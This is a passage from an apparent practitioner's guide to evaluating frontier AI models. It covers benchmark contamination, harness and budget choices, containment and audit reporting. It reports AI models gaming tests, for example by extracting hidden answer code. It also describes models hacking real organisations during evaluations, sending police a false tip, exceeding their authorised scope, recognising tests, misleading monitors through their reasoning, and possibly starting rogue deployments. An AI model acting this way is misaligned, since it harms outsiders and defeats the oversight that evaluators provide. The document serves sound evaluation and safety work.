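With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. To get stronger evidence at less cost, Oren and colleagues split the file into blocks. For each block *i*, they calculate

> sᵢ = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

and use a t-test to check whether the average of these differences is above zero. They call the method black-box, but most commercial services don't provide the log-probabilities it needs. In practice, it suits open models and evaluators with grey-box access.

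Researchers tested the method by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on data that included ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. The method easily detected every set that appeared ten or more times in the training data, became dependable at about four copies, and missed all three sets that appeared once. It can't detect paraphrased questions or a copy with the questions in a different order.

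If the published order isn't random, a clean model can fail the test. Oren and colleagues suspected this problem in at least 14 of the files that make up MMLU. As a control, they tested BioMedLM, a model trained only on medical papers, and it wasn't flagged on any of the benchmarks they kept. They found little sign of widespread copying in the popular open models of 2023. When *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks, however, it flagged every small open model except the base version of Gemma. When nearly every model fails, an evaluator should first check that the questions are in random order.

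### Comparing old questions with new ones

An evaluator with only an ordinary interface to a model can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model does worse on them than on the originals. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems, and called their new set GSM1k. People wrote 2,108 draft problems without help from a language model, and the researchers kept 1,205 after checking the answers and matching the difficulty. At that rate, an evaluator would need about 875 drafts to get 500 usable questions.

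The comparison is fair only if both sets are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues showed four old problems and one new one to people, who picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier.

Some models did up to 8 per cent worse on the new problems, and several of the Phi and Mistral models did consistently worse. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. They may still have seen GSM8K, because a capable model may solve new problems as well as memorised ones. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation, partly because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop. The researchers promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so evaluators should no longer treat it as unseen.

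Suppose a model answers 82 per cent of 500 public questions correctly, but only 74 per cent of 500 matched new ones. The standard error of the gap is

> √(0.82 × 0.18 / 500 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 500) = 0.026

or 2.6 percentage points. Dividing the 8-point gap by 2.6 gives a *z* of about 3.1, well above the usual threshold of 1.96. If the sets are equally hard, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 500 comparisons. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 13 points.

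With 50 questions in each set, the standard error is 8.2 points and *z* is about 1.0. The interval runs from −8 to 24 points, so the same gap could be due to chance. The evaluator needs about 420 questions in each set for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of 8 points.

Even the larger test can't distinguish contamination from a difference in difficulty. Testing a second model that can't have seen the public questions, perhaps because it is older than they are, would help. If it scores 3 points lower on the new set, contamination explains only about 5 points of the first model's 8-point gap. But if the second model's gap also has a standard error of 2.6 points and the errors are independent, the 5-point estimate has a standard error of 3.7 and a *z* of about 1.4, too low to rule out chance. An evaluator who tests many models should also expect about one false alarm for every 20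 clean models at the usual threshold.

### What models remembered of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published unusually direct evidence of contamination. It became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the problem description didn't clearly ask for. In its chain of thought, the model recalled that the parameter was added around version 4.1 of the software.

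OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each problem, GPT-5 received the description, the original fix and the tests, and had up to 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details. One AI judge rated how much each answer revealed. A second checked that GPT-5 hadn't supplied the details itself, and people reviewed the strongest cases.

All three models reproduced parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 wrote the exact code change when given a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and quoted a comment from it word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a problem's description and fix, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's identifier.

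These examples are much stronger evidence than a high membership score, because a model is very unlikely to guess a comment word for word. OpenAI published examples but no count of affected problems, so they don't show how much contamination raised each model's score. OpenAI also says that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it. Many of the problems have tests that require unstated details, so a model that remembers the original fix has an advantage over one that only understands the bug.

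OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model there could reproduce a complete fix.

### Who held the FrontierMath problems

Anyone who has a copy of a private benchmark can still train a model on it. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but Epoch disclosed this only around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported the model's FrontierMath score. A dispute followed in January 2025.

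Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch can test any model on the benchmark and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch admitted that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about these arrangements, and said it should have told them.

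According to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the FrontierMath material. One commenter on the post urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing. OpenAI staff denied training on the problems or using them to guide o3's development. No public evidence contradicts them, but outsiders couldn't verify the denial. A developer can also gain from a test without training on it, for example by choosing the version of a model that scores best.

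The 50 withheld solutions provide some protection, but OpenAI has the questions and could have its own mathematicians solve them. The set is also too small to detect moderate contamination. If a model scored 82 per cent on the other 250 problems and 74 per cent on these 50, the gap would not be statistically significant (*z* = 1.2). It would have to reach about 14 points to pass the usual threshold.

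Epoch promised to disclose funding and access more clearly. Our World in Data, which publishes FrontierMath scores, now tells readers that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has models among those tested.

### Which defences work

| Defence | Who carries it out | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Developer | Training on copies and some paraphrases | Outsiders can't confirm it, and the filter needs a copy of the test |
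| Held-out set | Evaluator or benchmark maintainer | Copying from the web | Each test on the developer's servers reveals the questions |
| Dated questions | Benchmark maintainer | Training before the questions existed | Useful only if the developer discloses when its training data ends |
| Regenerated questions | Benchmark maintainer | Reuse of memorised answers | Variants may differ only in small details |
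| Retiring questions | Benchmark maintainer and developers | Old leaks raising new scores | Breaks comparisons with earlier models |
| Ban on keeping queries | Evaluator and developer, by contract | Training on questions sent during a test | The evaluator can't see whether the developer complies |
| Restricted search | Evaluator | Looking up answers during a test | Makes the test less like normal use |

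Dated questions, as in the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, are among the easiest defences for outsiders to check, because anyone who knows when a model's training data ends can compare that date with a question's publication date. But Lau and colleagues couldn't find public cut-off dates for Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even a known cut-off date for a model's initial training data isn't enough, since developers often train the model on newer material later.

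Regenerated questions need new answers as well as new wording. Changing the numbers in an arithmetic problem provides both, but Zhang and colleagues point out that such variants cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. Changing only the wording is risky. Singh found that exposure still raised scores when the secret fact stayed the same.

For a safety test, the best choice is usually a held-out set of questions with strict control over who has access to it. The evaluator can divide the questions into a small public sample, a working set for routine tests, and a reserve that it uses once, on the version the developer plans to release. It should record everyone who has had the questions or the answers, and replace the reserve after using it. This is expensive when the tasks are long. An evaluator with 59 network-intrusion exercises can't afford 420 more to check for a gap in scores,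 so it has to rely mainly on keeping the exercises secret.

Embedded evaluators have more trouble keeping questions secret because they may have to run their tests on the developer's equipment. Their contracts should forbid the developer from keeping the questions, the model's answers or the evaluator's notes for use in training. The ban should cover answers because a transcript of a successful attempt is as useful for training as an answer key. The contracts should also let evaluators inspect the relevant logs, since they can't otherwise tell whether the developer has complied.

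### What decontamination can't establish

An outsider can sometimes prove that a model has seen a test, as OpenAI did with its rivals' models, but can't prove that it hasn't. Only the developer holds the full training data, and even its searches can miss paraphrases and translations. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical methods can't yet replace openness about where training data came from. An evaluator that needs a firm answer must therefore ask for what Brundage and colleagues call outside-the-box access, or have the developer run agreed searches and share the results.

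Whoever checks for contamination should report enough for readers to judge the check. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends recording what might have leaked, what access the check assumed, which data the evaluator used to calibrate the detector, how often the detector raises false alarms, and how much time passed between the benchmark's release and the model's training data cutoff. The date of the check also matters, because the next web crawl can contaminate a benchmark that is clean today.

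Decontamination also can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. The models' scores on written questions about laboratory work would still have been a poor guide to how much they helped the beginners in the biology trial, even if every question had been secret.

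## Running tests on a model that may cheat or notice the test

Even with secret questions and a correct answer key, an evaluator has many choices to make about how to run a test. It should make most of them before it sees a score, so that it can't pick the ones that give the result it wants. A sensible order is:

1. Fix the version of the model, its reasoning setting and which safeguards are on.
2. Choose the harness.
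3. Set the elicitation budget, which covers the tokens, time and attempts for each task and the effort spent on improving prompts and tools.
4. Write down how to score irregular runs, such as those in which the model cheats or refuses, or a tool crashes.
5. Check that the model can't reach anything outside the test.
6. Run each task several times.
7. Read the transcripts.
8. Report the result with its uncertainty and the choices behind it.

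### Harness and budget

In the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a model must work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

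| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The headline figures, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, are the best results on each harness and come from different effort settings. With maximum effort on both, the gap is 36 points. The effort setting hardly changes the score on the adapter but changes it a great deal on the Standard harness, where low effort scores worse than no effort.

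The 62.7 per cent score is suited to comparing companies because every model gets the same interface, while the 99.9 per cent score shows how well Astra performs with the features OpenAI built for it. An evaluator checking a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability should also use the stronger harness, since an attacker would. But ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so an evaluator who needs to look for cheating would have to negotiate access to that reasoning.

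Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported the effect of the same two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After Astra's launch, many outlets compared its score of 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

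Astra's better results also cost less, so higher spending doesn't prove that an evaluator tried harder to bring out a model's abilities. The evaluator should tune its prompts and tools on practice tasks, then raise the budget until the score stops rising. If the score is still rising at the largest budget the evaluator can afford, the evaluator should report that score as a minimum.

### How to score a run in which the model cheats

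METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. When it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50 per cent time horizon in three ways:

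| Cheating runs count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long a task can the model complete within the rules? |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How does the model do when it doesn't cheat? |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the suite's reliable range | How long a task can the model get a grader to accept? |

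A company deciding how much work to give the model should use the 11.3-hour figure, because work that only looks finished is useless to the company. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

The 11.3-hour figure may be too low when the claim is that the model lacks a capability, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Counting every such run as a success gives an upper limit from the same data. If the claim holds at the lower figure but not the higher one, the test is inconclusive.

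Discarding the runs where the model cheated is fair only if it cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks. In this case, discarding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. This is reasonable, but it relies partly on figures from the company whose model METR was testing.

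Cheating is common enough that every evaluator needs a rule for it. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, models cheated in 16 per cent of successful runs on the hardest tasks in METR's risk report on four developers. An evaluator that finds a loophole can close it, state the rules more clearly and rerun the task. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. The evaluator should still publish the original cheating rate, because customers will also give the model badly worded tasks.

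### Containing the test

Evaluators often test models' hacking skills without the usual safeguards, so the test environment has to protect outsiders. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application.

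All three incidents happened in environments that the commercial evaluator Irregular built. Models from OpenAI and Meta also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that Meta, too, confirmed a misconfiguration by its evaluator.

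In Anthropic's cases, the prompt told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for its target. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address, and the model attacked the real company after it had trouble reaching the simulated one. Irregular usually checks for such matches and attributed this one to "human oversight", according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*.

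Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, but said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. Both companies were at fault, since Irregular built the environment and Anthropic supplied models without safeguards and wrote a prompt that misdescribed the connection. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have caught the problem by checking the connections beforehand, watching the logs during the runs or reading the transcripts more thoroughly. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching might well have had time to stop them.

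Anthropic disclosed the incidents quickly once it started looking. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, contacted Irregular and the affected organisations four days later, and published its findings on 30 July. But the earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time it published hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic also missed a fourth incident in this review, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It found that incident in August while assembling transcripts for METR's independent investigation, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

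Irregular disclosed less. The Record reports that Irregular's published findings didn't include the total number of incidents, so readers couldn't tell whether there were more than the developers had announced.

Cutting off the internet would have prevented these incidents, but Irregular argues that some tests need controlled access because real attackers use the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model then took unauthorised actions online, and IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) says these included social engineering (manipulating people). Live access is therefore justified only when the claim under test depends on it and someone can block the model's actions as they happen.

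Ordinary tests need containment too. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on random web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, and the police department called the two-month delay "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It has dropped some public tests and moved others offline or rebuilt them, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

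A contract for a risky test should name who will check the isolation, who will watch the runs and have authority to stop them, and who will notify outsiders if something goes wrong. Someone should also complete the task within its rules before the first run. Anthropic admits that it had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its scope and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real.

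### Repeats and transcripts

The internal research model stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real, and Anthropic was at first cautiously optimistic about this. Anthropic later restarted the model from points within the same run, and it continued the attack in most of the new attempts, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

Repeating a task is not the same as adding a new one, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose an evaluator makes five attempts at each of 12 intrusion exercises, and the correlation between attempts at the same exercise is 0.5. The usual formula gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative:

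> 60 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) = 20

The claim in the opening section requires 59 independent tests. With only 12 exercises, the evaluator could never get the equivalent of more than 24, however many times it repeated them.

Reports should give a range as well as a central estimate. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the true value could be less than half the estimate or more than double it.

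Someone should read the transcript of every success, in case the model cheated, and a sample of the failures, in case the model refused or a tool broke. An AI monitor can do a first pass, but the tested model's reasoning can mislead the monitor. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that the environment was simulated. The monitor flagged about 50 per cent when the reasoning was removed. In the research model's incident, however, the monitor flagged the incident only because the model had written about the harm it caused. An evaluator should therefore run its monitor both with and without the reasoning.

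### When a model recognises a test

A test predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way in both. If it sometimes recognises the test, the rate of bad behaviour that the evaluator sees is a mixture:

> observed rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Here *r* is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, *a* is how often it misbehaves in those runs, and *b* is how often it misbehaves in the others. People who use the model mostly need to know *b*. After 300 runs without misbehaviour, an evaluator would normally be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. But if the model recognised the test in 80 per cent of those runs, only the other 60 provide evidence about *b*, and the upper limit for *b* is almost 5 per cent. If it recognised the test in every run, the evaluator has learned nothing about *b*.

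Similarly, if a model holds back in a capability test, repeating the test makes its low score more precise but no closer to what the model can do.

Evaluators can't measure *r* well, because models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment, but gave no rate. Most published figures measure bad behaviour instead, such as OpenAI and Apollo's 2025 counts of covert actions. In 2026, OpenAI tested whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A rate of zero means little without the number of runs.

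Anthropic built two tests based on the year's incidents. One was a hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside its scope. The other was a set of ordinary coding tasks that tempted the model to leave its test environment.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the environment in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
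| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newest models generally do better, but they rank differently on the two tests. Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in a third of the hacking runs, but someone who saw only the coding tasks would think it had stopped crossing boundaries.

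In every hacking run in which a model did severe harm, it had written that the situation was fake in some way. In 76 per cent of its severely harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 per cent, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed whoever it met there as bots or actors. The environment really was simulated, so these rates may overstate the danger in normal use. But Mythos 5 had written the same thing about the real internet. Anthropic suspects that its models lean towards this conclusion when they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

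Anthropic also misjudged the cause of the incidents because it relied on Mythos 5's written reasoning. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. It now thinks that the models interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly.

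More realistic scenarios reduce the problem but don't remove it. Anthropic finds it difficult to build an environment that a well-behaved model would believe is real, partly because a language model writes the human messages. An evaluator can instead start from a real transcript and change one piece of evidence at a time. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its environment was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

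Running the test on a model known to misbehave also helps. None of the eight Claude models in the table attacked Hugging Face in a simplified simulation of that incident, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat did attack it in 38 per cent of runs. So the simulation can at least detect a model with that tendency.

Records of actual use avoid the artificial setting of a test. METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But an incident can be recorded only after it happens, and only if someone notices it.

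Evaluators can also examine a model's internals, though the results so far are modest. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's activations "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements didn't match its internal state. The model was also more likely to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious faults. If later models misbehave much less, METR might worry more, since those models may only have learned to hide their misbehavior. A clean result is therefore hard to interpret, and METR says a traditional test before release can't settle the question without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

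### Signs that a run can't be relied on

- The evaluator doesn't name the model version, harness, reasoning setting or budget, or compares scores from different harnesses.
- The score was still rising at the largest budget, but the evaluator concludes that the model lacks the capability.
- The evaluator chose its rule for cheating after seeing the scores, or the verdict changes with the rule.
- Nobody has shown that the task has a solution within its rules.
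- Nobody read the successful transcripts, or only an AI monitor did.
- Refusals, crashes or blocked tools account for many of the failures.
- A clean result comes from a few runs, or from many attempts at a few tasks.
- The model often wrote that it was in a test, and the evaluator doesn't report those runs separately.
- A model trained to misbehave also passed.
- The prompt describes the environment wrongly, for example by saying that there is no internet access when there is.
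- Network logs are missing, or show connections that the evaluator didn't expect.

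## Writing the audit report and checking the auditor

METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report 16 days apart, and the reviews deserve very different amounts of confidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report for the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call it "relatively lightweight" and state that Anthropic could have vetoed it. The second, on automated research, was part of an assessment that took four METR researchers 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR describes its access near the top of each review, so readers can tell the two apart.

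### What the report should contain

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Readers also need to know what evidence the developer refused, what it redacted and when the conclusion stops applying. An evaluator that tested the opening section's claim about network intrusions might include these entries:

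| Part | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 2.1 with safeguards off, working alone in the stated harness on 59 exercises, with 100 million tokens for each |
| Exclusions | Other kinds of cyberattack, attacks with a human partner, models that the developer uses only internally |
| Assurance level | AAL-1; the evaluator took the developer's word that this is the version on sale |
| Evidence seen | All outputs, tool calls and network logs |
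| Evidence refused | Raw chain of thought, so the evaluator can't rule out deliberate underperformance |
| Reasoning | No successes in 59 exercises, which puts the true success rate below 5 per cent if the exercises are typical |
| Confidence | 95 per cent, for sampling error alone |
| Redactions | Two paragraphs about the harness, which don't affect the conclusion |
| Expiry | When the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools, and in any case on 1 May 2027 |

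Under "confidence", the evaluator should name the evidence the verdict depends on. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) criticised Anthropic for not spelling out which evidence would have changed its conclusion. METR had asked Anthropic early on to complete an "assurance checklist" covering the assumptions METR expected its own assessment to rest on. METR published the questions but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers.

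METR also grades each disagreement as minor, significant or critical, where critical means likely to change the key conclusion. An earlier version of the 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. METR gives the earlier figures only in a footnote. Evaluators should report both counts prominently, because a developer that fixed faults after an outsider found them may have similar faults in work that nobody checked.

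### When a conclusion expires

An evaluator examines one configuration at one point in time. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want reports to list the assumptions behind each conclusion, so that the conclusion lapses automatically when a key assumption fails.

Those assumptions depend on the claim. The intrusion test ran with safeguards off, so changing the filters wouldn't affect its result, but further training could invalidate it. A claim that the filters block dangerous requests could become false as soon as someone edits a filter, even if the model stays the same. New uses matter too, because a test of one agent working alone is a poor guide to what 1,200 agents will do with a shared message board, as OpenAI discovered in July.

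A conclusion can also cover later models if the evaluator sets limits in advance. In 2025, METR accepted that Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4 would hold for other models within a stated scope, and that Opus 4.1 fell within it. Limits that outsiders can measure, such as a maximum rise in benchmark scores, work best.

The contract should require the developer to tell the evaluator about new versions, new tools and serious incidents, since any of these may mean that a conclusion no longer holds. The evaluator can then repeat the tests whose assumptions have changed. For example, the evaluator would have to repeat all 59 intrusion exercises if the model had new weights, but none if only the chat window had been redesigned.

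This event-triggered review fails if the developer doesn't know anything is wrong. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk after discovering a gap it had missed for eleven months in the classifiers that screen for dangerous content.

Continuous monitoring can catch some faults of this kind. A program sends requests that the filters should block and raises an alarm when one gets through. If a fault let 5 per cent of requests bypass the filters, sending 50 random test requests a day would have a 92 per cent chance of exposing it on the first day (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The test requests have to take the same routes as customers' requests, or they will miss faults that affect only customers. An alarm can't show how dangerous a fault is, so people have to investigate the fault.

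### METR's reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It used AI research as an early proxy for other sciences. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

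METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several problems with the survey:

- The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covers everything from no risk to almost even odds.
- Five people first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them but not with the others, which could have biased the results towards low risk. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong, but it saw only summaries.
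- One heading described capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which hinted at the expected answer.
- METR's earlier trials with software developers had made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.
- The sample was small. Even if 16 randomly chosen staff had all agreed, as many as 17 per cent of their colleagues could have disagreed.

METR also disputed Anthropic's inference that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. METR argued that progress could still accelerate enormously if AI systems ran all the experiments and people chose only the overall direction.

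METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied substantially on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any risky science. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. The verdict is useful because METR judged whether Anthropic was right separately from whether Anthropic had shown it. The review doesn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, and the same survey would have been weak support for a similar claim about it.

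METR (2026) wrote two versions of its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five people it followed up with had never directly answered the question. The original review lists this as a significant issue. The updated version, which assumes Anthropic will make the correction, drops it and one minor issue. METR recommends the original. Having two versions is clumsy, but the original describes the mistake in its executive summary. The updated summary lists no problems with how Anthropic presented its evidence, and METR explains the mistake in a footnote and an appendix, where a hurried reader could miss it.

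The main question in the November review was whether Anthropic had reached one of its own thresholds. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic reaches this threshold when AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

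Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

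METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold. It published the review 113 days after that date, alongside an assessment of Anthropic's pace in October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces a central finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is too wide to distinguish a factor of 1.97 from a factor of 2, so Anthropic's public wording was too definite.

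METR's full report on that pace was about 100 pages long before Anthropic heavily redacted it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

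### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI covered the agents these companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR wanted to know whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its internal models and their raw chains of thought, along with non-public information about what the models could do, how fast the company was progressing, and how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which also drew on its tests of public models and its three-week exercise at Anthropic.

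METR organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

The companies approved disclosures but had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. This gave METR more editorial independence than before. But any company could withdraw silently before it approved its disclosures, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. A company with an alarming private report would have had the most reason to withdraw. METR could remove this doubt next time by naming the participants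 at the start.

METR also admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, and customers can't tell from the report which one manages its agents best. METR stands by its conclusions but says it did not design the pilot "to provide robust accountability".

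### Checking the evaluator's work

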